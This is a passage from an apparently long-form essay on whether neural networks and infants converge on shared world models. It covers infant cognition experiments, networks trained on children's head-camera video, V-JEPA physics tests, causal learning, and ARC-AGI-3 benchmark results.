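Networks might agree because engineers build them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had an average similarity (CKA) score of 0.864 before any training and only 0.612 after it. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared designs and the shared statistics of language, not to a common model of reality. This is a serious problem for comparisons between language models that read the same text. It matters less for comparisons between pictures and captions, because shuffling the captions reduces the overlap to chance without changing either network. Any agreement above chance must therefore come from something a picture shares with its own caption. Shared methods may still affect which common features the networks pick out, and Huh and colleagues concede that researchers' preference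 for human-like systems could contribute to convergence.

The networks may also agree because people made all their data. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement on categories is "expected from overlapping internet data". People photograph weddings more often than dentist's appointments, and probably write about them more. Networks trained on the photographs and on the writing could therefore agree about what is common or what goes together and still be wrong about everyday life.

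This explanation is compatible with a shared world, since people's categories also reflect real differences between things. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) presents a theorem for a type of network that learns by predicting representations. If two kinds of data depict one world, and the examples that training pairs relate the same states of that world, the representations will match except for a rotation. The theorem shows that a shared world can be enough to produce a match, but not that it explains the agreement between existing models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a criterion for what a representation is about, or researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of reality.

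Models of physical matter are a useful test because the laws of physics, rather than habits of description, determine how atoms behave. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol, and others receive the positions of its atoms in space. Agreement between these two kinds of model exceeded the highest values reported for vision and language. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations more like those of the best model.

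These results make it less likely that human habits of description explain all convergence. But many of the models learned from the same scientific datasets, and Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data influenced the representations more than design did. Their study also came before the correction for chance. They compared only each model's last layer, so they did not inflate the scores by searching for the best-matching pair of layers. Their main measure emphasises neighbours, which makes it less vulnerable to the effect of width, but their results from global measures are less secure.

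They also took models trained mostly on materials and tested them on molecules unlike anything in the training data. Nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information, and by the global measures these representations were more alike than those of familiar materials. Networks can therefore have similar representations because they all miss the same distinctions, so similarity is evidence that they have learned the same features of reality only where they also predict well.

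## Learning from what an infant sees

People who already understood the world chose what to include in photographs, captions and scientific datasets. An infant has only what reaches its senses, which is the situation Plato and Aristotle disagreed about. Psychologists have spent decades testing what infants know, and researchers now train networks on video from head-mounted cameras worn by young children.

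### What infants appear to know

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke makes the leading nativist case in her book *What Babies Know* (2022). In her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), she argues that infants have at least six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. These systems work automatically and unconsciously from birth, and they represent things the senses do not show directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object or the purpose of a person's action. For example, core knowledge of agents might lead an infant to expect someone who wants a toy to reach straight for it, and core knowledge of number might help the infant notice how many toys there are, whatever they look like. Spelke thinks children learn so quickly because they start with these systems.

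Young infants cannot answer questions, so experimenters measure how long infants look at things. They typically show an infant one display repeatedly until the infant's interest declines, and then show two new displays. If the infant looks longer at one of them, the experimenters infer that the infant saw it as the bigger change.

Philip Kellman and Spelke used this method in 1983 with four-month-olds, who saw a rod with its middle hidden. The infants then saw either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. If the visible ends of the first rod had moved back and forth together, the infants looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that they had taken the ends to be parts of one object. If the rod had stayed still, they looked equally long at both displays. So the infants relied on shared motion and did not assume that aligned ends belong together.

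In a related method, called violation of expectation, infants see two similar events, one of which is physically impossible. For instance, a ball might roll behind a screen and not be there when the screen is removed. These experiments suggest that five-month-olds expect hidden objects to go on existing, an expectation psychologists call object permanence. But infants miss things that seem obvious to adults. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed infants two very different objects that came out from behind a screen one at a time. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised to see one object than two.

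### What looking times can show

When an infant looks longer at one display than another, this shows that it can tell them apart, but not why it looks longer. It may simply prefer the pattern. The rod experiment partly guards against this, because a general preference for broken rods would also have appeared when the rod stayed still. Spelke adds that experiments on what infants reach for agree with those on where they look.

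Even if infants have the expectation, they may have learned it. An infant who is awake ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours of experience by five months. According to *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), the psychologist Jean Piaget thought object permanence develops gradually as infants act on things. In *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) praise Spelke's evidence but object that her theory leaves out the developmental processes that produce the knowledge.

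Spelke reports that newborns also see a partly hidden moving rod as complete, though only if it moves in rapid jumps. This is better evidence for an innate ability than anything a five-month-old does, because newborns have had much less time to learn. But it is debatable whether seeing a rod as complete counts as knowledge. In her *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), Spelke lists the borders between core knowledge, perception and thought among the issues that 25 commentaries raised.

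### Animals raised in controlled conditions

Experimenters can control everything an animal sees, which they can't do with a human infant. Eleanor Gibson and colleagues raised rats in the dark and then put them on a "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. A sheet of glass made both sides equally safe. The rats avoided the deep side the first time they saw light. Cats raised in the dark walked onto both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side as their vision improved over a few days. They could not have learned that the drop was dangerous from walking on the glass, because it had always held them.

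An ability can be present when an animal first sees and still depend on activity before birth. Spelke describes recordings from fetal mice in which the retina, before it has received any images, produces patterns like those an animal sees as it moves forward. This activity might build or sharpen the system for judging depth. If so, the brain would be training itself on its own signals, a little like the transformer that was trained on random programs before any Wikipedia text. The ability would be innate in the sense that it comes before visual experience, though a process of adjustment would have produced it.

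Newly hatched chicks are especially suitable for these experiments because they can walk on their first day and need no parent, so an experimenter can control everything they see from hatching. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that chicks raised with a single object can recognise it from new viewpoints and pick it out from a background, and that they show object permanence. The paper contrasts the chicks with machine-learning systems, which typically need thousands to millions of labelled images.

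Even a single object provides a chick with many images. At ten views a second, the chick would see 36,000 in an hour. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), Justin Wood and colleagues simulated a chick's chamber, recorded what a virtual animal would see as it moved around, and trained convolutional networks on the images. The networks learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints, as chicks do. A learner with no built-in knowledge of objects may therefore be able to acquire this ability from a very restricted visual world. The experiment did not test whether the networks would expect the object to persist when hidden.

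### Words and categories from one child's video

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a fairly generic network could learn what words refer to from the experience of one child in Australia. The child wore a head camera for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of this video, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

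One part of their model turns a frame into a vector, and another turns an utterance into a vector. Training makes the two vectors more similar if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less similar otherwise. When someone says "ball", a carpet and a chair may also be in view. But over many such moments, a ball is in view more consistently than any particular carpet, so the vector for "ball" moves closer to those for pictures of balls.

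In the test, the model received a word and chose among four pictures, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. One set of pictures came from the child's video and covered 22 words. The other covered 64 words and showed unfamiliar examples of the objects on a white background.

| Model | Pictures from the child's video | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
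| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

Shuffling the utterances reduced the score to about chance, so the model had learned from words and sights occurring together. On images of the child's own surroundings, it scored close to CLIP, a model trained on vastly more data. On new pictures, the child-trained model's score was modest, and it scored above 50 per cent for just 16 of the 64 words.

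These results are good evidence that association can get word learning started. The recordings covered only about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours, so the child had far more to learn from than the model. But the model had the advantage of transcripts that already divided the speech into words, which infants have to do for themselves. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), which trains models on 863 hours of video from many children, says that questions remain about how robust and general such learning is.

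Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained generic networks on video from individual children, without words. Part of the training taught the networks to give similar representations to different views of the same image. They conclude that a network can learn broadly useful visual representations from a sample of one child's experience without strong built-in biases. However, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, point out that networks of this general kind do much worse when trained on children's video than on curated photographs. These networks also usually need labelled examples before anyone can use their representations for a task, and infants get few labels.

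### Detecting impossible events

Recognising a ball does not require knowing that it still exists when it is behind a sofa. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts the violation-of-expectation method to test networks for this knowledge.

They studied V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. Most such networks predict pixels, so they have to predict details like the position of every leaf on a tree. V-JEPA instead has an encoder that turns video into representations, and a predictor that estimates the hidden part's representation from the visible part. Because the encoder learns along with the predictor, it can discard unpredictable details.

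To test V-JEPA, the researchers show it the beginning of a video and have it predict the representation of what follows. Its "surprise" is the distance between this prediction and the representation of the actual frames. The videos come in pairs, one possible and one impossible, and the network is right about a pair if its surprise is higher for the impossible video. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

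V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but only 66 and 62 per cent on two other tests. A leading model that predicts pixels and two multimodal LLMs, which take video as well as text, did little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA did well on object permanence and on detecting when an object changed shape. A smaller version did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions, which involve how objects affect each other.

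Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. Even a version of their model trained on 128 hours of unique video scored over 70 per cent on every property they tested in that experiment. But every version processed the equivalent of 30 years of video during training, so this one went through its 128 hours about 2,000 times.

### Why a high score may not mean object permanence

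Meta researchers then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and then either changes course or goes straight on. Going straight on is possible without the obstacle and impossible with it, so a network cannot succeed just by rating one kind of motion as more surprising.

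| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| VideoMAEv2, a pixel predictor | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal LLM | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Human adults | not tested here | 96.4% |

These are each model's best results from several runs. The fall in V-JEPA's score could mean that it has the right expectations but handles complicated scenes poorly, or that surprise is a poor measure of what it has learned. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes to tell possible from impossible videos using the representations of several video models, including V-JEPA 2. The probes were right only 55 to 68 per cent of the time, so changing the measure does not close the gap.

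Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, directly examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for a hidden object. They made pairs of videos that differed only in whether a ball continued to exist within a hidden region, then checked whether the network's prediction for that region was closer to its representation of the ball or of the empty background. For one version of V-JEPA 2, the prediction was closer to the ball in 92 per cent of 60 scenes just after the ball disappeared, but in none of them 0.27 seconds later. Yet this version scored 84.2 per cent on IntPhys.

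The network still held some information about the ball. When the researchers also hid 90 per cent of the rest of the picture, as in its original training, it favoured the ball for 1.1 seconds. Further training on artificial scenes of balls in boxes made it predict the ball reliably when a box reopened, and raised its IntPhys score to 93.3 per cent. But similar training without boxes raised the score just as much. So a network of this kind can learn to keep track of hidden objects, but a good IntPhys score does not show that it has learned to.

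Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, used a falling ball to show that prediction error can mislead as a measure of surprise. They placed either a solid platform or a gap under the ball, which then stopped or kept falling. On average, V-JEPA 2 had a higher prediction error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. So with the platform in place, the error was higher when the ball landed than when it passed through the platform. The experiment covered only one simple kind of scene, but one where a grasp of solidity should matter.

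Infants' looking times have a similar weakness, because total looking time does not show what held the infant's attention. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, cite an eye-tracking study that detected sensitivity to unexpected events from looking at particular regions but not from total looking time. They then compared two measures in a V-JEPA network partway through training: surprise over the whole picture and surprise at the place where the violation happened. The measures led to different conclusions for 43 of 150 pairs of videos. Nativists and empiricists who rely on violation of expectation both need this kind of check.

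### Intuitive physics from children's video

V-JEPA learned from internet videos, which people film and edit for an audience. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained it instead on SAYCam, 472 hours of head-camera video from three children, including the child in the word-learning study. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, which is chance. This is little evidence of a problem with children's video in particular, because a much larger V-JEPA trained on over a million hours of other video scored only 52 per cent in the same comparison.

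Xu and Cai trained V-JEPA on BabyView, an 868-hour collection of head-camera recordings. It scored near 50 per cent on one set of possible and impossible events and only in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys, where V-JEPA trained on internet video had done well. Their network was also smaller and had much less training than the one trained on internet video, so the content of the recordings may not explain the difference.

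Aw and colleagues got much better results from BabyView by changing the network's task. Their BabyZWM receives one complete frame and 10 per cent of another from a fraction of a second later, and must predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network needs the visible patches of the second mainly to infer how things have moved.

The researchers then use the trained network to find objects without giving it any labelled examples. They shift one small patch of a cup in a picture of a cup on a table, and have the network predict the rest of the picture. If the network has learned how cups move, the whole cup shifts in its prediction but the table does not. The parts that move together count as one object. BabyZWM did this about as well as several systems trained on human labels, and it correctly identified the farther of two points over 90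 per cent of the time. Training on 132 hours of video from a single child gave similar results on most tasks.

BabyZWM also scored close to 100 per cent on most parts of a new test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand removes its support. V-JEPA 2 did as well with its usual training but not when trained on BabyView. But the test is fairly easy. It shows the model where the hand ends up, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting picture is. The test also does not cover object permanence, because BabyZWM works with only two frames and cannot remember an object that has gone out of sight.

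Aw and colleagues call their approach "architectural nativism". The network's design, learning method and procedures for reading out answers are innate, while its knowledge of how things look and move comes from experience. They think this challenges strong nativist claims about innate concepts. But the procedure for finding objects builds in the principle that things that move together belong together, which is very close to what Kellman and Spelke found in four-month-olds. A nativist could fairly call that a piece of core knowledge about objects. BabyZWM therefore supports neither side as well as it supports a compromise, in which a small amount of the right built-in structure can let a system learn a lot from limited experience.

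### From what a network learned to what infants learn

As with language, if a network learns a fact about objects from video, such input is enough for at least one learner, but infants may not learn the fact the same way. The amount of data is hard to compare, because a five-month-old with 1,500 waking hours has seen more than twice as much as all of SAYCam but cannot replay every hour 2,000 times, as V-JEPA's training did. Age matters more. SAYCam starts when the children are six months old and BabyView at about five or six months, and by then infants already seem to expect hidden objects to persist. These recordings therefore cannot show how infants acquire that expectation, if they learn it at all. Testing this would require video from the first months of life, when infants see less clearly and can hardly move around.

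The choice of network matters too. On the same BabyView recordings, BabyZWM succeeded at simple physics where V-JEPA 2 did not, and versions of BabyZWM that hid equal shares of both frames did substantially worse on other visual tasks. Chemla and Nefdt's objection to researcher-selected designs applies here, because the successful design may contain the bias in dispute. Evolution could have given infants an equally useful design, but whether that design resembles BabyZWM's is an open question.

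Children also partly choose what they see. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (2021) found that infants' views of the objects they attended to were more varied than their parents' views. This variety can help learning. In *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play*, Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues (2023) trained networks on videos of people handling objects, and found that the networks later classified images better if they had learned to treat different views of an object as equivalent. If infants turn things over and look longest at what surprises them, their existing knowledge affects what the camera records. A network with no core knowledge, trained on those recordings, might then benefit from choices the child made using core knowledge.

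So far, this has not made children's video easier for networks to learn from than internet video. One possible reason is that the recordings leave out the child's own movements. When a child turns its head, the whole image moves. The child knows that it turned, but a network has to work this out from the pixels. Su and colleagues suggest that networks may need data about a child's movements as well as its view. This fits Piaget's view that infants discover that objects persist by acting on them.

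## A third answer: forming and testing causal theories

Piaget's idea that infants learn by acting on things is part of his theory of constructivism, which rejects both usual answers about where knowledge comes from. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Gopnik explains why many developmental psychologists agree with him. Babies' thinking has abstract structure from birth, so it is hard to believe that they only collect statistics. But that structure changes as they gain experience, so it can't all be innate. In her version of constructivism, children form theories about what causes what, and revise or replace them when evidence contradicts them.

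### Children as scientists

Gopnik (2004), in *Finding our inner scientist*, illustrates this with children's understanding of beliefs. An experimenter shows a child a candy box that turns out to contain pencils. Three-year-olds then say they always thought it contained pencils, and that anyone else would think so too. Four-year-olds understand that they were wrong about the box and that other people may make the same mistake. The younger children's errors are so consistent that Gopnik thinks they come from a theory of the mind that doesn't yet include false beliefs.

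Gopnik cites evidence that experience, not just age, helps children overcome this mistake. Younger siblings in large families understand false beliefs sooner than only children do. In another study, experimenters showed children that their predictions about what other people would say were wrong. A month later, these children were more likely to understand false beliefs than children who had not seen this evidence. The second finding is more convincing, because younger siblings may differ from only children in other ways. Even so, the children in the second study may already have been close to changing their minds.

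To study causal learning directly, Gopnik and her colleagues built the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on top of it. The experimenter calls these blocks blickets, and the child has to work out which blocks are blickets. In a version Gopnik published with David Sobel, Laura Schulz and Clark Glymour in 2001, three- and four-year-olds saw these two sequences.

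| On the machine | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block A alone | Music | Music, three times |
| Block B alone | No music | No music once, then music twice |
| A and B together | Music, twice | Not shown |

In both sequences, the machine plays music two of the three times B is on it. A learner who only counted how often B and the music occurred together would judge B the same way in both. But the children were much more likely to call B a blicket in the second sequence. In the first, A explains all the music, and adding B makes no difference.

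This rules out only the simplest kind of association. In some associative theories, cues compete for credit, so A would take the credit from B in the first sequence. These theories don't explain as easily how children use what they learn. Gopnik reports that children can choose the right blocks to start or stop the machine, and that in similar experiments they infer hidden causes when the visible ones can't explain what happens.

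Gopnik suggests in Conversations with Tyler that children may be better than adults at discovering unusual causes, because they are less committed to the usual ones. Suppose some evidence is four times as likely under an unusual rule as under the usual one. An adult who gave the unusual rule a probability of 0.05 should raise it to 0.17, and a child who gave it 0.4 should raise it to 0.73. Both have reasoned correctly, but only the child now thinks the unusual rule is probably true. If unusual rules are as rare as the adult expects, the child will also be wrong more often.

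Gopnik's account still includes a good deal that is innate. She writes that infants seem to be born believing that people are special, and that newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue. The second claim is doubtful, because Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants and reported in 2016 that they found no such imitation. The theory depends more on some general assumptions about evidence. For example, children seem to assume that the examples they see are representative, and that their own and other people's actions work like good experiments. Gopnik compares these assumptions with the visual system's assumption that both eyes are receiving light from the same objects. Children's assumptions about evidence apply to gears and illnesses as much as to people, so they are fairly domain-general. Gopnik disagrees with Spelke mainly because she thinks experience can overturn the theories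 children start with, whereas Spelke's core knowledge lasts for life.

### When watching is not enough

A learner can't answer some questions about causes just by watching, no matter how long it watches. Suppose a woman records each day for 100 days whether she drank a lot of coffee and whether she slept badly, but not which came first.

| | Slept badly | Slept well |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 40 days | 10 days |
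| No coffee | 10 days | 40 days |

Suppose a woman records each day whether she drinks coffee and whether she sleeps badly. If coffee keeps her awake, she might drink it on half of all days, and sleep badly on 80 per cent of the days with coffee and 20 per cent of the days without. If sleeping badly makes her want coffee, she might sleep badly half the time, and drink coffee on 80 per cent of the days when she has slept badly and 20 per cent of the others. In both cases, the probability of coffee and bad sleep on the same day is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probabilities of the other three combinations match too. She could not tell the two explanations apart by keeping the same records for another thousand days.

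An intervention would test a causal theory. Suppose a friend tosses a coin each day to decide whether to have coffee. Pearl writes "do(coffee)" for this kind of action, to distinguish it from merely observing that she had some.

| Probability of bad sleep | If coffee causes bad sleep | If bad sleep causes coffee |
|---|---|---|
| She chose to have coffee | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| She chose not to | 0.2 | 0.2 |
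| do(coffee) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| do(no coffee) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If she drinks coffee because she sleeps badly, giving it up won't improve her sleep. A system could predict her diary entries perfectly without being able to show whether she should give up coffee, as with the barometer and the network that predicted orbits.

A learner can sometimes identify causes from observation when there are three or more variables. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn but are otherwise unrelated. If the lawn is wet and it did not rain, the sprinkler is more likely to have been on. If something about the lawn caused both the rain and the sprinkler, they would also be related across all mornings, not just those when the lawn is wet. The learner can therefore use these relationships to infer the direction of causation, but only if it can assume that no hidden factor produced them.

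Children do not have to rely on such patterns, because they can intervene. Schulz, then Gopnik's student, made a box with two gears and a switch. When a child flips the switch, both gears turn. Gear B still turns if the child takes off gear A, but A stays still if the child takes off B, so B must be driving A. A hidden camera recorded four-year-olds who were alone with the toy and knew only that one gear moved the other. They quickly carried out the tests they needed to find out which gear it was. They could also work out the answer by watching an adult do the same tests.

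### World models written as programs

Gopnik's early work left open how a child's mind could represent a causal theory and reason with it. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who also worked with Perfors on the study of nested grammars, proposes in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that the child's mind uses something like probabilistic programs. These are computer programs that make some choices at random.

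A simple program for simulating canoe races might toss a coin to decide whether each of four paddlers is strong or weak. The team with more strong paddlers wins, and another coin toss settles a draw. Suppose that Sam and Kay beat Val and Gale. To estimate the probability that Sam is strong, the computer runs the program many times, discards the races that Sam and Kay lose, and counts how often Sam is strong in the rest. The proportion approaches 11/16, or about 0.69, compared with 0.5 before the race. If Val had a stomach virus, the programmer can make her count as weak. The win is then weaker evidence that Sam is strong, and the probability falls to 0.64.

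The same method works for objects. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick built a model that reconstructs a tower of blocks from a picture and simulates the next few moments with a rough physics engine, like those in video games. Its predictions of whether a tower would fall closely matched people's. It also predicted people's answers to a question it had not been designed for, whether bumping a table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones. A learner that had only stored which towers fall could not answer that question.

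People also reason about situations that nobody has written a program for, such as a race in which one paddler has just had an energy drink. Tenenbaum and his colleagues suggest that the mind writes a small program for each new situation from pieces it remembers. In their prototype, an LLM turns a description of some races into code and lists factors that might matter, such as strength and effort. A separate program then calculates the probabilities. The prototype's judgements were much closer to people's than those of an LLM alone, especially when the description included unexpected facts. Tenenbaum calls the results preliminary.

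Tenenbaum thinks the ability to model the world and choose actions is innate. He says mice have it too, and that it explains how animals learn so much from so little. He contrasts this with LLMs, which start with a simple way of learning patterns and acquire everything else from data. But his evidence does not show that the ability is innate, because the programs show only that people reason as if they had such models, which they might have learned to build. He also admits that scientists wrote at least part of the code in the successful models, so how people come to have such code remains an open question. In the newer prototype, an LLM writes the code, which it learned to do from text.

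### Learning to experiment by reading

During pretraining, an LLM only receives text and can't change anything to see what happens. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote Pearl's conclusion that systems that only fit observed data cannot get beyond association. He would be right about LLMs if all their text were like the coffee diary, but people also write about what happened when they gave up coffee, replaced a fuse or tested a drug. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment don't become mere observations when someone reads about the experiment instead of running it.

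They tested how far this could take a learner by training a transformer on records of an expert working with systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal connections were different each time. The expert changed each variable in turn, watched the effects, and then chose an action to make one variable as large as possible. The transformer's only training task was to predict the expert's actions.

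In every training example, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the transformer choose its own actions on systems where changing D was the best way to increase E, or part of the best way. It discovered the connection by experiment and achieved close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert strategy than to rules based on correlations. In a second test with ten variables, where cues marked five as relevant, it experimented on the right ones even in combinations that had not appeared in training. A learner can therefore learn from records alone how to find causes, and use that method to find a cause absent from those records, though it still has to intervene on each new system.

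Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model that had only been pretrained. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object would earn a reward. The prompt included four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could solve problems where the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

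These results counter the claim that passive learning rules out causal knowledge, but the models relied heavily on choices people had made. The expert's strategy was already good, the systems were small, and the transformer had the right number of inputs and outputs for them. For Chinchilla, the researchers selected the examples that worked best on similar problems. Lampinen and colleagues also expect that learners able to act during training will develop more robust strategies.

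### Do LLMs only pass on what people know?

Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, not intelligent agents. They compared these models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. In Conversations with Tyler, Gopnik asks her host, the economist Tyler Cowen, whether he or the Berkeley library knows more. A library contains more information than any person, but we don't think of it as a scholar. On this view, an LLM may contain a lot of structure, but people found that structure and the model passes it on.

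Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik had tested a version of this idea in 2023. In one of their problems, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a teapot with a round base or a stove. Rulers and compasses often go together, but the teapot is the useful choice. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time, and adults about 96 per cent. GPT-4 did so about 76 per cent of the time, and an older OpenAI model less than 10 per cent. When asked which objects go together, GPT-4 did nearly as well as the children.

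The researchers concluded that the models were better at imitation than at innovation. This was a reasonable description of most of the models they tested, but GPT-4 already scored within ten points of the children. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. Testing those models would require new problems, since the original ones have been in print for three years.

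Cowen objects in the interview that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can prove theorems and solve economics problems that he has just made up. Gopnik replies that people's reasoning also leaves patterns in text, and that the models reproduce those patterns. She says she would be impressed if the models designed experiments from which people learned something new about the world.

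Her reply makes the theory hard to test. If following a pattern of reasoning learned from people always counts as passing on what they know, no proof or discovery by a model could be evidence against the theory. Scientists also learn to reason from other people, and nobody thinks this prevents them from making discoveries. Her remark about experiments is more useful, because it describes something that a mere store of information could not do. It also fits the results of Lampinen and colleagues, whose transformer learned its method from an expert but used it to find a connection that the expert's records did not contain.

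Training by reward also lets newer LLMs learn from more than text, because a model can try something, see it fail and try something else. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. But a proof is not an experiment, so this result doesn't settle whether such a model can find out how an unfamiliar world works.

### Discovering the rules of a game by playing it

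ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games that tests this on a small scale. It is the third in a series of benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. As the ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys or select a square, but gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine rules that the player discovered earlier. The designers checked that random play would almost never solve a level beyond the easy first ones.

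Chollet wanted to compare people and machines without testing what they had read. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore lists what a test-taker may need to know in advance, and the list is close to Spelke's core knowledge. In ARC-AGI-3, the list includes the persistence of objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

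The benchmark does not require this knowledge to be innate. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier competition in the series, describes children as typically acquiring it before the age of four. An LLM that does well presumably acquired it in training, because its designers did not build it in.

The scoring rewards players who learn in few moves. If a good human player needs *h* actions to complete a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

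(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap on the credit for being faster than the human. A model that takes 20 actions where the human takes 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so the model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

The foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation kept only games that met this threshold. Many had six or more successful players.

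When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for OpenAI's new model. Each came from a different harness, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

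| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Official test at release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8, rather than the 99.9 and 7.8 that many news reports compared. That is still a very large improvement, but the harness clearly matters too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations greatly improved its results. So some of the low scores depended more on what a model could remember than on what it could work out. People also remember their earlier reasoning, so the Provider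 Adapter is a reasonable test of learning, though not of one company's model against another's.

Astra, running at its highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even models able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It recorded where objects were, how they affected each other and what it planned to do, in a compact notation it had made up for the game. In a separate test, it could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way around, then added rules for fighting and for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. These programs resemble the small, temporary world models that Tenenbaum describes, although Astra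 wrote them without a separate system for reasoning about probabilities.

It also resembles the child with the gears, who forms an idea of how the toy works and then tests it. Some independent developers build this kind of testing into their systems. One entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* checks that a proposed rule accounts for everything recorded in the game so far before making another move based on it. The leaderboard's scores are self-reported and come from the easier public games, so they are poor evidence of how well the approach works on new games.

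### Experience before the test

The private games were new and Astra was not told their rules, so its results are strong evidence that an LLM-based system can discover structure by acting, rather than only passing on what people have already written about a particular case. This counts against the cultural-technology view if that view sets a limit on what models can do. The view could still be right about where their abilities come from, because a model may well have learned how to investigate from people's descriptions of their own investigations.

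The games are also much simpler than the world a child investigates. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals fixed. The same action always has the same result in the same situation, so one trial can establish a rule. Someone trying to find out whether coffee is ruining her sleep needs many trials and has to consider what else has changed. People also designed the games to be solvable, so there is always a fairly simple rule to find. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence.

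The scores are even weaker evidence of how efficiently Astra learns overall. *ARC-AGI-3* counts the actions a player takes in a new game, but not the experience the player brings to it. The foundation believes that companies' models had already trained, intentionally or not, on a lot of material resembling its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used the benchmark's code for colours without having been told it. A company could also generate many games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. This would be less useful because the private games are meant to differ from the public ones, but it is still possible.

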